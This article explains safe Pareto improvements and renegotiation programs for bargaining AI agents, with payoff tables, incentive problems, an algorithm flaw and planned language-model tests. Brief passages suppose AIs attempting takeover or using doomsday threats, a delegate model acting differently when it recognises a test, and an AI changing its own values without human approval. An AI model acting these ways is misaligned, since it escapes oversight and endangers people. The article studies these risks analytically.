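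The commissions must also treat the harmless clash as a disaster. If they valued it at 1, demanding the desert would be better for each country whatever the other did. Both would then always demand it, and a country that would otherwise have won it outright would get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe for that country.

### A renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build safe Pareto improvements out of what they call renegotiation programs. Suppose A originally planned to demand 50 out of 100, and B planned to demand 80. In plain language, A's renegotiation program works like this:

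1. Read B's program and check whether it is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it isn't, bargain exactly as A's original program would have.
3. If it is, work out what would happen if the two original programs bargained with each other.
4. Check which outcome each renegotiation program proposes instead of that result.
5. If the proposals match, carry out A's part of the proposed outcome.
6. If they don't match, carry out A's part of the original result.

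In this example, the original demands add up to 130, so step 3 results in a clash and both sides get nothing. Suppose both programs then propose to give each side what it would have got by conceding. A gets the 20 left over from B's demand for 80, B gets the 50 left over from A's demand for 50, and the remaining 30 goes to nobody.

DiGiovanni and colleagues require that the proposed outcome never leave either player worse off than the original result and sometimes leave at least one better off. The fallback meets both requirements. If the demands are compatible, the programs keep the original result. If they clash, each player gets whatever the other's demand leaves, which can't be less than zero because neither can demand more than 100. Adding the fallback to both programs is therefore a safe Pareto improvement for any pair of original demands.

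The table compares it with two simpler policies for A, which demands 50 in every case. A's payoff comes first.

| B's demand | A never accepts less than 50 | A yields after a clash | Both use the conditional fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 80 | 0, 0 | 20, 80 | 20, 50 |
| 90 | 0, 0 | 10, 90 | 10, 50 |
| 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 100 | 0, 50 |

If A yields, B gains a point for each extra point it demands. With the conditional fallback, B gets 50 after a clash whether it demanded 80, 90 or 100. A gets no more from the fallback than from yielding, so the fallback helps A only by giving B less reason to demand a lot. The drawback is that when B demands 80, 30 points go to nobody.

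The programs must rule out any later bargaining over the leftover 30, so that it is actually wasted. If B expected to split it with A afterwards, B could get 65 by demanding 80, which is better than accepting 50.

This fallback gives the same result as Stuart Armstrong's alternative to Yudkowsky's rule and has the same weakness, which is that B loses nothing by making a spiteful demand. A could discourage such demands by proposing a fallback worth 49 to B instead of 50, provided B's program proposed the same outcome.

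In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their work is connected to ideas from Yudkowsky and Armstrong. They say their own contribution is to prove that, under certain conditions, each player would choose to take part.

A fallback can be a less destructive conflict instead of a division of the prize. In the example in DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs, A and B, demand 50 and 80 percent of the influence over a successor's values, and B's original program triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. Their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without the device. Another option is to simulate a war and honour the result.

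### Reasons not to take part

Agents may all be better off if they all adopt a fallback, but each may not want to. DiGiovanni describes three risks for an agent that is willing to join. The other side may join but bargain more aggressively, refuse to join and still bargain more aggressively, or join but insist on a different fallback.

To reduce the risk from a partner that joins, an agent can require participation independence, meaning that the partner demands the same whether or not the agent takes part. Suppose B would demand 80 from A if A used a renegotiation program and 50 if it didn't. A would get 20 by taking part and 50 by staying out, so it should stay out. If B would demand 80 in both cases, A would get 20 by taking part and nothing by staying out, so it should take part.

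In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, renegotiation programs meet this requirement automatically. The players choose their programs independently, so B can't change its demand in response to A's choice, and the renegotiation starts from the original demands.

But B may have chosen a high demand because it expected a fallback. Suppose A will certainly accept an even split and may also accept 20. B must choose between demanding 50 and demanding 80 without knowing whether A will accept 20. The table shows how likely A must be to accept 20 for a demand of 80 to get B more on average than a demand of 50.

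| What B gets after a clash | B should demand 80 if the chance that A accepts 20 is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 50 | 0% |

If a clash would leave B with nothing, B should demand 80 only if A is fairly likely to give in. But if B expects a fallback worth 50, it risks nothing by demanding 80. Economists call this problem moral hazard, as when insured drivers take less care.

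A can lose more from B's higher demands than it gains from the fallback. Suppose A always demands 50, and B would demand 80 in 30 percent of cases if neither had a fallback. A would then get 50 in 70 percent of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 35. A fallback of accepting 20 when B demands 80 would raise that average to 41 if B's demands stayed the same. But if the fallback led B to demand 80 every time, A's average would fall to 20.

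A stricter requirement, which DiGiovanni calls "foreknowledge independence", would prevent this. It requires an agent to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. If B demands 80 from everyone only because it expects most of them to have fallbacks, it satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Its demand would also be incompatible with that of any A that demanded 50 and had no fallback. The agenda leaves open whether agents need to meet the stricter requirement.

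### Agreeing on which fallback to use

Two agents willing to compromise can still disagree about the fallback. If A's program proposes 40 for A and 50 for B, while B's proposes 20 for A and 70 for B, the proposals don't match and the clash remains. The agents then face their original bargaining problem again, this time over the fallback.

The second algorithm from DiGiovanni and colleagues lets each program list all the fallbacks it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that the two sides can't both improve on. For example, A might accept any fallback that gives B no more than 50, and B might accept any that gives A no more than 20. The best outcome on both lists gives A 20 and B 50.

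A program's list can depend on the other program, because adding an outcome can leave it worse off. Suppose both lists include a fallback worth 40 to A and 45 to B, and B's list also includes a second fallback worth 20 to A and 50 to B. If A added the second fallback to its own list, the rule might pick it, and A would get 20 instead of 40. A should therefore offer the second fallback only to programs with which it couldn't reach the first.

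The main theorem gives a minimum payoff that the lists can guarantee each player. A deal is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A player's minimum is what they would get from the efficient deal that is worst for them. Under the theorem's assumptions, players are willing to use programs that guarantee everyone at least this minimum.

To illustrate the problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting for their principals. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

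The first two slots are efficient, and the worst that either principal can get from them is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees each principal at least 1, which the third slot provides. An assistant can safely offer this slot as a fallback because it gives the other principal no more than they would get by conceding.

The theorem guarantees much less when the players can divide the 100 any way they like. One efficient deal gives everything to A and another gives everything to B, so the guaranteed minimum is zero for each, the same as having no deal. The fallback of 20 for A and 50 for B is still a safe Pareto improvement, but the theorem doesn't show that A and B would choose it. The theorem would guarantee exactly 20 for A and 50 for B if the only available deals ranged from an even split to 20 for A and 80 for B.

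The guarantee matters most when a clash is worse than complete surrender. If failing to agree on how to divide the 100 led to a war in which each side lost 50, a guaranteed minimum of zero would rule out the war. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the theorem can't guarantee more than this minimum in general. A player may believe the other side will probably accept a fallback that favours the player, and so have no reason to offer a more generous one.

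### The flaw in the published algorithm

In 2026, DiGiovanni acknowledged that the second algorithm needs reworking. Its proof relies on modified programs that offer the guaranteed minimum to any counterpart that uses the algorithm, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates. Lukas Finnveden had pointed out that a counterpart therefore has little to lose by being aggressive.

Suppose the available deals range from an even split to 20 for A and 80 for B, and their original demands are incompatible. Both programs would accept a compromise that gives A 35 and B 65. B considers removing this compromise from its list and insisting on 80, without knowing whether A's program will accept 20.

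If A has no other fallback, B gets 80 if A gives in and nothing if it doesn't. Insisting on 80 is then better for B than accepting 65 only if the chance that A gives in is above about 81 percent. If A also unconditionally offers the minimum outcome, 20 for A and 50 for B, then B gets 50 even when A doesn't give in, so B should insist on 80 if that chance is above 50 percent. A meant the offer to prevent a complete failure, but it may lead B to reject the compromise.

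The proposed fix is to make the offer conditional. For example, A's program could offer the minimum only if B's list is at least as generous as it would have been without that offer. If B removed the compromise to exploit A, B would lose the fallback worth 50, and the required chance would return to 81 percent.

DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional looks like a straightforward solution, but has yet to confirm formally that it works. Until then, the theorem depends on the assumption that if A adds the minimum to its list, B will not respond by removing outcomes that are better for A. The flaw makes this assumption doubtful.

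### What the agents must believe

The proofs also assume that agents who refuse to use fallbacks won't punish those who use them. More precisely, if two programs don't end up renegotiating, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's original program. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a renegotiation program then behaves just like the original, so there seems to be no reason to treat it differently.

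If A offers a fallback only to agents that don't demand extra from fallback users, and B wants that fallback, B has a good reason not to demand extra. But A can't influence B by threatening to withhold a fallback that B doesn't plan to use.

Such an agent might also judge others by a crude proxy, such as whether they use fallbacks. Suppose B believes that 70 percent of agents with fallbacks would accept 20 out of 100, compared with 50 percent of other agents. Demanding 80 would bring B an average of 56 from agents with fallbacks and 40 from others. Proposing an even split would bring B 50, so it should demand 80 only from agents with fallbacks. If A has a fallback but would never accept 20, it gets nothing from B, but it would have got 50 without the fallback.

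B could avoid this mistake by reading A's program more closely. But an agent may not want to use detailed information about its opponents, because it fears they will exploit this. If B adjusted its demand whenever it saw that an opponent would never yield, other agents would have a reason to become unyielding. DiGiovanni lists the use of crude proxies as an unresolved objection. Macé and colleagues had earlier called their assumptions about beliefs "mild".

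The published results also require agents to commit independently of each other. In practice, one agent may announce its program first to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but says this needs more careful checking.

If A publishes its program first, offering a fallback may also reveal private information about A. DiGiovanni and colleagues note this possibility for renegotiation programs, but their results assume that both sides already know each other's payoffs, which leaves no such information to reveal. A government that offers a fallback, however, may be the one that is more afraid of war, and its opponent may demand more after seeing the offer. The conditional fallback then has the same problem as other signs of flexibility, even though its terms don't reward higher demands.

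### Checking what an agent would have done

To enforce participation independence, A has to know both what B demands and what B would have demanded if A had not taken part. If the programs are short, A could run B's code against a version of its own program without the fallback and see whether B's demand changes. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's code exactly and recognise whether it follows the required structure.

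An AI delegate that runs on a language model would be much harder to check. B might instruct it to make the same demand whether or not A has a fallback, but the model might not follow the instruction. B could let A test a copy of the delegate. If the delegate broke the rule in 5 percent of negotiations, A would need 59 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. A would also have to make sure B used the same model and instructions in the real negotiation, and that the model didn't behave differently when it recognised a test.

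Checking a delegate's goals might be easier than checking how it would have behaved in every possible negotiation. DiGiovanni suggests studying whether surrogate goals could help with this. A surrogate goal gives an AI something new to care about, so that others will threaten that new thing instead of something valuable.

Suppose a company's AI cares slightly more about protecting a worthless file than about protecting the company's real data. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the file. If the AI refused to pay and the extortionist deleted the file, the company would lose nothing of value. To avoid encouraging extra threats, the AI must be almost exactly as likely to give in to a threat against the file as it would have been to a threat against the data. The extortionist also has to believe that the AI really does care more about the file.

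DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands first can make them as aggressive as it likes, knowing that others will later direct their threats at something worthless.

Developers could accidentally rule out this option by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, for example because a war has killed them all. The exception would need tight limits, because an AI might use it to justify a change its developers would not have approved.

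### Whether language models can use these policies

A reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni replied that they probably would, but that they or the people directing them might first make commitments that rule out fallbacks.

CLR's researchers have found that current language models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background, though the models help with some tasks. DiGiovanni describes this evidence as anecdotal. CLR plans to test whether models recommend hasty commitments, overlook fallbacks that would clearly help, or wrongly classify a policy as safe. The tests will start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that instruct other agents.

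Those tests would show whether models understand conditional fallbacks, but a model that understands one might still treat it as a sign of weakness. To test this, an experiment could show a negotiating model its opponent's program, which would be one of three that each demand 50 out of 100. One never accepts less, another yields after a clash, and the third has the conditional fallback. Some of the negotiating models would be able to use the fallback, and the others would know that they couldn't.

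If models that couldn't use the fallback still demanded more from the third program than from the first, they would be relying on the kind of crude proxy DiGiovanni worries about. If only the models that could use it demanded more, moral hazard would be the likelier cause, and a less generous fallback might help. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many models, because Erdogan and colleagues found that revealing limits made some models' deals more equal and others' much more lopsided.
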